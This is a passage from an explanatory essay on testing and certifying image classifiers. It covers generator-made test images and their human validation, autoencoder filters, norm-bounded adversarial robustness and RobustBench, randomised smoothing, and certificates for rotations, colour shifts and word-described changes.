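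The researchers also had five workers label each image and took the majority vote. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of these votes were correct. The researchers then generated 1,000 failing tests per digit for each of two networks with certificates of robustness to small pixel changes. People gave the intended label to 86.6% of the images for one network and 88.8% for the other. The certificates still hold because they do not cover images this far from the training digits.

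These averages hide large differences between digits. About 96% of the images meant to be 8s kept their label, but only 48% and 57% of those meant to be 1s did, so a tester who relied on the averages would trust the labels on the 1s far too much. Perhaps a small extra stroke is enough to turn a 1 into something else.

In 2020, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed learning the allowed changes from pairs of images instead, such as photographs of the same room under different lighting. A network g receives the first photograph x and a latent vector z, and learns to produce the second. Given a new photograph x, testers can then use any image g(z, x) for which ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε. The pairs are the evidence that these changes preserve the label, since both photographs in a pair show the same thing. The network learns only the kinds of change that the pairs contain, so if they differ only in lighting, it won't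 learn how a dog looks from behind.

### Tests written as requirements

A tester can also describe the images in words. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from requirements that pair a description of an image with what the network must do. For example, if an image shows a single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, an ImageNet classifier must choose one of the 59 bird labels. If another vehicle is in the same lane and less than 10 metres ahead, a driving network must not accelerate.

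The researchers generated their images with Flux, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description. Prompting Flux with the driving requirement alone produced plausible roads, but some cars faced the wrong way and the viewpoint kept shifting. The researchers therefore labelled the training images with the terms in each requirement, selected the images that matched its description, and trained a small addition to Flux only on those.

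Automatic classifiers judged that 91.9% of the resulting images matched their descriptions, across 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving. The lowest rate for a driving requirement was 65%, though some images the classifiers rejected looked correct.

The team also examined 30 failing images in each of the ten cases where the network passed less than 90% of its tests. Most of the images matched their descriptions, but those for one driving requirement did not. The requirement was that the network must accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. All 30 failing images showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network had good reason not to accelerate.

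Mozumder and colleagues report false positive rates below 11.5%, including 11.3% for this requirement. These are shares of all tests, but a tester usually wants to know what share of the reported failures is false. Here that share was probably close to 100%. If even a tenth of the failures had been genuine, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a 4% chance of containing none (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The researchers then removed pictures with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the training images and generated 1,000 new tests. The network failed one, and that image didn't match the description either.

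Another requirement was that the network must slow down if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The failing images did show a red light, but it was far down the road. The generator had followed the requirement correctly, but the requirement was too broad. The researchers suggest limiting it to lights within 25 metres.

### What people saw in the tests

Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators by showing their output to 220 people. DLFuzz and DeepXplore change pixels. DLFuzz adds slight noise, while DeepXplore changes the brightness or adds small patches. DeepJanus stores a digit as a set of curves and bends them. Sinvad changes a latent vector, and the tool from Dunn and colleagues changes the output of a generator's early layers.

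Every test started as a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza, and ended as a picture that the network misclassified. Each tool made 100 tests from MNIST, 100 from a set of house-number photographs called SVHN, and 20 from ImageNet. Two people labelled each picture or said that it didn't belong to the task. In the table, the first figure is the share of pictures that people recognised as belonging to the task, and the second is the share of those that still had the original label. Both exclude pictures on which the two people disagreed.

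| Tool | MNIST | House numbers | Pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Dunn and colleagues | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |

The two generator-based tools made digits that nearly everyone could read, but more than 40% of them were no longer 5s. In the most extreme case, Sinvad's house numbers looked real, but people read 91% of the recognisable ones as a digit other than 5. A tester who assumed they were all 5s would have recorded many faults, most of them false.

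DLFuzz, which makes the smallest changes, did best on MNIST and nearly as well on pizzas. This supports the idea behind norm-bounded tests that very small pixel changes rarely alter a label. Its 50% on house numbers is harder to explain, but people may have misread some of the originals too, because the photographs are only 32 pixels wide and often include parts of neighbouring digits. The surveys contained only generated images and an easy attention check, so they can't show how often that happened.

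Dunn and colleagues' tool kept the correct label in all 20 pictures tested, but they were all pictures of pizza. A tool that kept the label only 86% of the time would still get 20 out of 20 in about one trial in twenty. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Dunn and colleagues' tool did better than Sinvad on pizzas because it keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training, which Sinvad does not.

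### Automatic checks

Asking two people about every picture is slow, so researchers have tried to filter out bad tests automatically. Dola and colleagues built a filter from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short latent vector and then rebuilds the image from that vector. A network trained only on handwritten digits should rebuild a new digit well and a picture of a shoe badly. The filter estimates how probable the original image is given the rebuilt version, and rejects images that score below a cut-off. The tester chooses the cut-off by running the filter on the training data and on an unrelated set of images, such as clothes for a digit classifier, and picking the value that best separates the two.

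According to Riccio and Tonella, Dola and colleagues used this filter to show that pixel-based tools produced many invalid tests. These tests also raised coverage scores, which measure how much of a network a set of tests activates, so a test set could look more thorough because it contained more unrecognisable pictures.

Riccio and Tonella compared the filter with SelfOracle, which also uses an autoencoder but needs no unrelated images. It learns how large the rebuilding errors usually are on training images and rejects anything with an unusually large error. The researchers conclude that the two filters matched people well, with an average accuracy of 78%. But people had found most of the images recognisable, so a filter that never rejected anything would also have scored well. Adding up their published counts for all the tools and datasets gives this comparison:

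| Filter | Unrecognisable images rejected | Recognisable images rejected | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dola and colleagues | 40 of 95 | 216 of 819 | 70% |
| SelfOracle | 29 of 95 | 107 of 819 | 81% |
| Accept everything | 0 of 95 | 0 of 819 | 90% |

Both filters agreed with people less often than a filter that accepted every image would have. About four in five images that SelfOracle rejected were recognisable.

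The filters fail because they check whether an image resembles the training data, not whether people can recognise it. MNIST digits have a completely black background, so both filters rejected many readable digits with a little noise around them. But neither filter rejected any ImageNet tests. ImageNet photographs contain so many textures and edges that an autoencoder trained on them can rebuild almost anything, including Sinvad's incoherent pizzas.

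Even a perfect filter of this kind would not check whether an image's label is correct. Both filters accepted all 100 of Sinvad's house-number images, because a convincing 3 looks as much like the training data as a convincing 5 does.

### Which generator to use

The tools in that study used different search methods, so we can't tell from it how much the results depend on the generator. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used the same search method with three kinds of generator: variational autoencoders, generators trained against a second network (GANs), and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

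Each generator produced 100 starting images per task. The search kept the images that the classifier labelled correctly and randomly altered their latent vectors, producing 25 versions at a time. In each of up to 250 rounds, it kept the versions that came closest to a wrong answer, then combined and altered them. The researchers ran every search twice, once with a small initial step and once with a step ten times as large. Two people then labelled each failing image, and 364 people took part in total.

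The table shows the number of usable tests, meaning images that the classifier got wrong but both people recognised and labelled as intended. The first number is for the small step and the second for the large one.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 / 36 | 5 / 42 | 6 / 12 |
| House numbers | 7 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 37 |
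| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 / 9 | 23 / 23 | 39 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 21 / 15 | 36 / 44 | 65 / 63 |

The diffusion model was clearly best on photographs of objects, and the GAN was best on MNIST. (The study's text credits the diffusion model with up to 32 times as many usable CIFAR-10 tests as the GAN, but its own counts of 37 and 5 give a ratio of about seven.)

Counting only failures would have been very misleading. With the large step, the GAN produced 69 failing CIFAR-10 images, of which 5 were usable. The diffusion model produced 95 failing images of house numbers, of which only 4 were usable, and 73 failing images of pizzas, of which 63 were usable.

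The comparison on ImageNet somewhat favours the diffusion model, which had already been trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. The researchers then trained it separately on teddy bears and on pizzas, while the GAN had to cover all 1,000 classes. But the diffusion model is much slower, taking about two seconds per image compared with 0.02 seconds for the GAN. The small-step search for pizzas took 84 rounds on average, or more than an hour per starting image if the model generates each round's 25 versions one at a time.

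### Equal steps, unequal changes

All of these searches use a size that someone chose by hand. Zhao and colleagues widen the range in steps of 0.01, Song and colleagues set ε for each latent value, and Dunn and colleagues measure an l_2 length inside the generator. These are still norms, applied to latent values or values inside the generator instead of pixels. A small latent change usually alters a picture more naturally than pixel noise does, but training a generator doesn't ensure that equal distances produce equal changes in meaning.

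The effect of a larger step can be hard to predict. When Maryam and colleagues made the diffusion model's initial step ten times as large, the share of recognisable house numbers that kept their label fell from 58% to 18%, but the corresponding share for CIFAR-10 images rose from 62% to 69%.

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how latent distance relates to visible features. They studied classifiers that first identify named features, or concepts, and then predict the label from them. They tested these classifiers with one generator for birds and another for ten everyday classes of animals and vehicles. They moved random latent vectors by a set l_2 distance and used automatic classifiers to count how many features switched between present and absent.

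| Latent distance | Birds: features changed, of 15 | Everyday classes: features changed, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 2.14 | 2.11 |
| 0.5 | 3.15 | 4.09 |
| 0.8 | 4.10 | 8.36 |

The two generators behave almost identically up to a distance of 0.3, then diverge. Increasing the distance from 0.5 to 0.8 changes about one additional feature in the birds but more than four in the everyday classes. A tester who chose a distance budget by looking at birds and then used it with the other generator could allow twice as many changes as intended.

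Counting changed features also misses some differences between images. When the researchers directly switched exactly two features of a bird, an ordinary classifier changed its answer 58% of the time. A latent move of 0.3, which switched about two features on average, changed the answer 75% of the time. The move probably also altered aspects of the bird not covered by the 15 features.

That 75% can't be read as an error rate, because the task has 200 bird species, some of them very alike, and changing a couple of features might turn one species into another. Zhang and colleagues took the original label to be whatever two classifiers agreed on, and nobody checked which species the altered pictures showed. In the everyday classes, the ordinary classifier changed its answer on only 0.02% of pictures even at a distance of 0.8, where more than eight features had changed. Without human labels,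 a tester can't tell whether those features had little to do with the class or the classifier kept its answer when it shouldn't have.

### Rare cases and unchecked passes

Testers use generators to reach images that norm balls exclude, but generators also miss some images. In the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, the autoencoders and GANs learned from the same images as the classifier under test. If every castle in those images is under clouds, the generator may never learn to produce one in sunshine, the image that would expose a classifier's reliance on the clouds. GANs can also produce only a narrow range of images that leaves out much of the variety in their training data.

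Written requirements help here because a tester can describe the rare case they want. Mozumder and colleagues deliberately chose combinations of features found in less than 1% of the MNIST and face images. One was a very thick 7. Their digit classifier is 99.5% accurate on ordinary test images but passed fewer than 90% of those tests. However, the generator had few examples of these combinations to learn from, fewer than 300 in some cases, and the labels on those examples can be wrong. The researchers checked ten face photographs that human annotators had labeled as showing glasses and wavy hair but the automatic classifiers had rejected. Five lacked the glasses or the wavy hair.

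So people still have to look at the pictures, which is the work that norm-bounded tests were meant to avoid, but they only need to look at a sample. Thirty images were enough to show that the failures at green lights were false alarms, and a similar sample from each class would have revealed the problem with the 1s.

In these studies, though, people mostly judged images that the network got wrong. Invariance errors count as passes, so to find them a tester also has to show people a sample of the passing tests.

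## Why norm-bounded tests persist and what can be proved beyond them

Convenience explains much of the pixel norm's popularity. A tester needs only the two images to measure a change, whereas named changes such as rotation need someone to set their limits, and learned distances and generators need a trained network that may be wrong. Two stronger arguments for the norm are that a network that fails on tiny changes can't be reliable, however well it does elsewhere, and that norm balls are simple enough for mathematicians to prove things about them.

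### What a fixed rule makes possible

An l_infinity budget of 8/255 is the same limit in every laboratory. A program can check whether an image obeys it, and can correct an image that exceeds it by clipping every value that moved too far. This correction is much harder with LPIPS, which also relies on a neural network that an attacker can fool, whereas pixel distance needs only subtraction. An exact limit also helps to settle disputes, such as Fort's over an attack that had exceeded its budget.

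In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers who propose a defence must state exactly what an attacker may do, because otherwise no experiment could disprove their claims. Other researchers had quickly found errors in the evaluations of most published defences. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded attacks "highly limited" and accept that these attacks don't match real threats perfectly, but think such a well-defined problem helps people make careful progress.

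Testers search for the worst case instead of sampling at random because random tests can easily miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A gradient-based search may find it much sooner, at least inside a norm ball.

A shared rule also lets researchers compare networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of networks tested on the same datasets, with the same budgets and the standard attacks of AutoAttack. They exclude defences that behave randomly or run a search while classifying, because these often make attacks harder to carry out without making the network much more robust.

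However, the rankings depend on the chosen budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found that moving away from RobustBench's usual budget changed the rank of nearly every network. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under l_2. The paper suggests plotting accuracy against the size of the change and ranking networks by the whole curve, as Borji suggested for blurs and rotations. This method still uses a norm but doesn't require choosing a single budget.

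### A toy game and its critics

Goodfellow compared the norm ball to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is convenient. He valued the game of defending against changes inside the ball because it was clear and very hard for defenders to win, but he said it wasn't relevant to most practical purposes. He had hoped that some simple method would do well both on images inside the ball, which can be given the original image's label, and on images outside it. Instead, the best results came from training directly against changes inside the ball, and the resulting defences didn't work outside it. The later benchmark by Kang and colleagues was somewhat more encouraging, since norm-based training also helped against snow and small warps.

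A month after Goodfellow's lecture summary, Gilmer and colleagues, a team that included Goodfellow, criticised researchers who presented the toy game as security. They describe five kinds of attacker:

- one who receives an image and may make only changes that nobody can detect;
- one who receives an image and may change it freely as long as it keeps its content, such as a recognisable person;
- one who may submit any image that looks real;
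- one who may submit any image with the required content, such as a cat;
- one who may submit anything.

A small norm ball resembles only the first of these situations. Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one realistic example of an attacker who would have to follow them. Such an example can sometimes be given for a norm, and Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier work on spam detection because its authors had justified an l_0 limit.

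Their criticism doesn't apply to people who use the norm for basic research, and it matters less to a tester looking for faults in a network than to someone defending it. But a tester still needs a reason to believe that a network that resists changes inside the norm ball will be more reliable on the images it actually receives.

### A necessary condition that networks still fail

Carlini and colleagues argue that a network that fails on norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail on more realistic ones too, although resisting norm-bounded changes doesn't make it robust to realistic ones. The first claim follows directly when the realistic changes include all the norm-bounded ones. An attacker who may alter a photograph in any way that keeps its content may also add invisible noise, so the network's worst-case performance against that attacker can't be better than against norm-bounded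 changes alone.

This argument has two limits. It requires a perturbation budget too small to change the correct label, because a network should change its answer when the label changes. It also requires an attacker, or an accident, that can produce the necessary pixel values. Someone who can only put a sticker on a road sign doesn't control each pixel, so they may not be able to produce the images that fool the network.

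A network that fails inside the norm ball can still do better than norm-trained networks on some other kinds of change. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images in the heaviest artificial fog, while three norm-trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in that test set.

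Even the best networks fail at perturbation budgets too small to change most images' correct labels. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the RobustBench scores in July 2026, when the newest listed network dated from 2024. The table shows the most robust network for each dataset.

| Dataset and l_infinity budget | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
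| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On both datasets, the attacks turned about a fifth of the correct answers into wrong ones. RobustBench's undated list of downloadable networks has lower top scores, 73.71% and 59.68%. It lists the two networks in the table at 73.10% and 58.92%, probably because it also counts attacks stronger than AutoAttack. Ordinary networks score 0% on both datasets.

Invalid images explain only some of the CIFAR-10 failures. After Bartoldson and colleagues removed those images, the network they tested still failed on about one image in five. Newer kinds of model have the same weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered vision-language models' descriptions of images by changing pixels by 4/255 or less.

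Norm-based training also has a cost. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Goodfellow suggested choosing between two networks by estimating what share of their inputs will be attacks. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison is 91.0% accurate. If it got every attacked image wrong, the most robust network would be the better choice only if at least q of the images were attacks, where

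(1 − q) × 91.0 = (1 − q) × 78.80 + q × 62.12

This gives a q of about 16%. The same calculation for CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary classifier is 99.5% accurate, gives about 7%. A network that is rarely attacked may therefore be more useful without the training, although a tester would still want to know about the weakness.

### How to prove that an answer stays the same

A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. One common way to produce one, randomised smoothing, works with almost any classifier because it only needs to run the classifier many times:

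1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, with a typical size of σ per pixel value.
2. Run the network on all the copies and count its answers.
3. Output the most common answer.
4. Use the counts to calculate a number p such that, with high confidence, at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get this answer.
5. If p is more than one half, certify every image within an l_2 distance R of the original, where

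R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, about 84% of the area under a bell curve lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above its centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose a tester runs the network on 100 noisy copies and gets the answer "palace" every time. If the true share of "palace" answers were below 93.3%, the chance of 100 in a row would be less than 0.933¹⁰⁰, or about one in a thousand. The tester can therefore use p = 0.933 with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.5, the certified distance is 1.5σ.

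This works because the noisy copies form a cloud centred on the photograph, and the cloud moves only as far as the photograph does. If 93.3% of the cloud gets the answer "palace", then in the worst case all the other answers lie beyond a flat boundary 1.5σ from the centre. If the photograph moves towards that boundary by less than 1.5σ, the cloud's centre stays on the "palace" side. More than half of the cloud therefore stays there too, and "palace" is still the most common answer.

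With σ = 0.5, the certificate covers changes with an l_2 length of up to 0.75. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, a change of that length moves each value by only about half a step out of 255. The noise that the network had to withstand typically moves each value by about 127 steps. Using a thousand times as many copies, 100,000 in all, increases the certified distance only about two and a half times, to about 3.8σ, even if all the copies agree.

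The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so the original network may still change its answer on an image inside the ball. There is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that an unlucky sample led the tester to certify too much. Other methods avoid this risk by tracking the range of values each part of the network can take, but they may fail to certify a stable network. None of these methods proves that the answer is correct, as shown by the certified digit classifier that disagreed with people.

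### Rotations and colour shifts

A certificate can cover a set of inputs other than a norm ball. If a formula describes a change to an image, a proof can cover only the images that formula produces.

Take a toy classifier that compares two pixels and answers "left" if the left one is brighter. In the image (0.7, 0.4), the left pixel is ahead by 0.3. If each pixel may change by up to ε independently, the lead can shrink by 2ε, so we can prove that the answer stays the same only for ε below 0.15. Now suppose that both pixels brighten by the same amount b. The lead is then

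(0.7 + b) − (0.4 + b) = 0.3

whatever b is. The proof covers any brightening up to 0.3, where the left pixel becomes completely white. That is twice as far as the norm-ball proof reaches, because the pixels must now move together.

Rotations are harder because each pixel's new value depends on its neighbours. A program can calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the angle runs from, say, 0 to 2 degrees, then carry these ranges through the network to bound the score for each label. If the lowest possible score for "palace" is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, the network classifies the image as "palace" at every angle in that range. The pixel ranges allow many combinations of values that no rotation produces, so the proof can fail even when the label stays the same at every angle. Splitting the angles into narrower intervals reduces this problem.

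*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepG, a 2019 method by Balunović and colleagues, as an example of certification for geometric changes. This kind of proof establishes a range of settings, such as rotation angles, over which the network's answer stays the same. It relies on the assumption that every setting in the range preserves the correct label, which is reasonable for a palace rotated by 2 degrees but not for a 6 rotated by 180.

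The main drawback is that someone has to write the formula. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no simple enough formula for changes in weather or facial features. Paths through a generator's latent space can represent such changes, and other researchers have proved results about these paths, but the generator needs plenty of training images for each kind of change.

### Changes described in words

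Yang and colleagues avoid this extra training by using models such as CLIP, which turn both pictures and descriptions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Every embedding has a length of 1, and the model chooses the label whose embedding points in the direction closest to the picture's. To certify a picture of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, they take two descriptions that differ by one word, such as "gyoza" and "triangular gyoza". The two embeddings define a plane. The researchers turn the part of the picture's embedding that lies in this plane towards "triangular gyoza" and keep the rest fixed:

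γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥

Here φ is the angle, e₁ and e₂ are the axes of the plane, r is the length of the part inside it, and z⊥ is the part that stays fixed. The difference between the scores of any two labels is then

A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C are known numbers. Setting this to zero gives the exact angles at which one label can overtake another, so the researchers know the model's answer at every point on the arc. In their example, the answer remains "gyoza" for 77% of the way towards "triangular" and then becomes "samosa".

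The calculation is exact for embeddings, but applying it to the pictures a tester cares about assumes that moving towards the embedding of "triangular gyoza" has the same effect as making the gyoza in the picture more triangular. Yang and colleagues allow for a mismatch of up to δ between matching pictures and descriptions, and certify only the parts of the arc where the winning label has a large enough lead. They don't estimate how large δ is for real pictures.

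To check the link, they collected sequences of images in which one feature gradually changes. They measured the share of each arc on which the answer stayed the same and compared it with the share on an arc fitted to the images. The average difference was at most 9.6 percentage points for sequences made with generative models, but 26.8 points for real photographs of aircraft from different viewpoints. They used the vision-language model itself to order the real photographs, so even this check isn't fully independent. They also warn that some differences were zero because the answer never changed.

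The oracle problem arises again in the gyoza example. Near the end of the arc, the most similar photographs in the dataset showed samosas. The model's change of answer could be a mistake about a triangular gyoza, or it could be correct because the embedding now represents a samosa. A person can't judge which, because there is no picture at that point on the arc to label.

### Noise shaped by nearby images

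*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the majority vote of randomised smoothing but changes the noise. For each image, the method finds the 500 nearest training images and identifies the directions in which they differ most. It adds a lot of noise in those directions, less where the neighbours are more alike, and none where they don't differ. The certified set is a stretched ball, or ellipsoid, that reaches furthest in the directions with the most variation.

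The test used 100 photographs of faces and a network that classifies each face as smiling or not. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of photographs for which the majority vote was both correct and certified.

| Noise scale σ | Ordinary smoothing | Shaped smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 92% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 86% |

Under heavy ordinary noise, the network answered "no smile" for every face, which was right for 45% of them and easy to certify because the answer never changed. The comparison still exaggerates the advantage of shaped noise, because the same σ produces changes of different sizes for ordinary and shaped noise. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that further tests with matched sizes suggest the choice of directions matters too.

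The method assumes that differences between neighbouring images are changes that could plausibly happen to the image being tested. It finds the neighbours by l_2 distance, so it depends on pixel distance being meaningful over short ranges. This is plausible for face photographs in which the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place. The researchers say it is less plausible for ordinary photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere.

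A plausible change can also alter the correct label. The researchers say their shaped noise alters smiles and opens or closes mouths, and they count this as an advantage over random specks. But the network's task is to detect smiles. With σ = 1 and 100 matching answers, the ellipsoid extends 1.5 times the neighbours' typical spread in any one direction. If one of those directions turns a smile into a neutral expression, the certificate may guarantee the wrong answer for part of the set. Nobody asked people to label the altered faces, so we don't know how often this happens.

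The proof also assumes that the noise chosen for the original photograph stays fixed while the photograph changes. If a system receives the changed photograph as a new input, it will find different neighbours and use different noise, so the certificate doesn't cover its answer.

### Exact proofs and relevant sets

Ordinary smoothing can prove that a network's answer stays constant across a set of images without assuming anything about what the images mean, but that set leaves out most of the changes a camera would record. Shaped noise and changes described in words come closer to those changes. Their mathematics is just as rigorous, but the sets are only as relevant as the neighbours or embeddings that define them. If the neighbours or embeddings are wrong, the proof is still valid, but it applies to a different set from the one the researchers intended.

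Certificates for rotations and colour shifts are a good compromise when the expected change has a formula, because they are exact and the set they cover consists of real pictures. They are also much easier to check. To see whether a palace still looks like a palace when rotated by up to 2 degrees, a tester can look at a few pictures between the two extremes, since only the angle varies. The l_infinity ball around a CIFAR-10 image is a box with 2³⁰⁷² corners, so a tester can look at only a tiny fraction of them.
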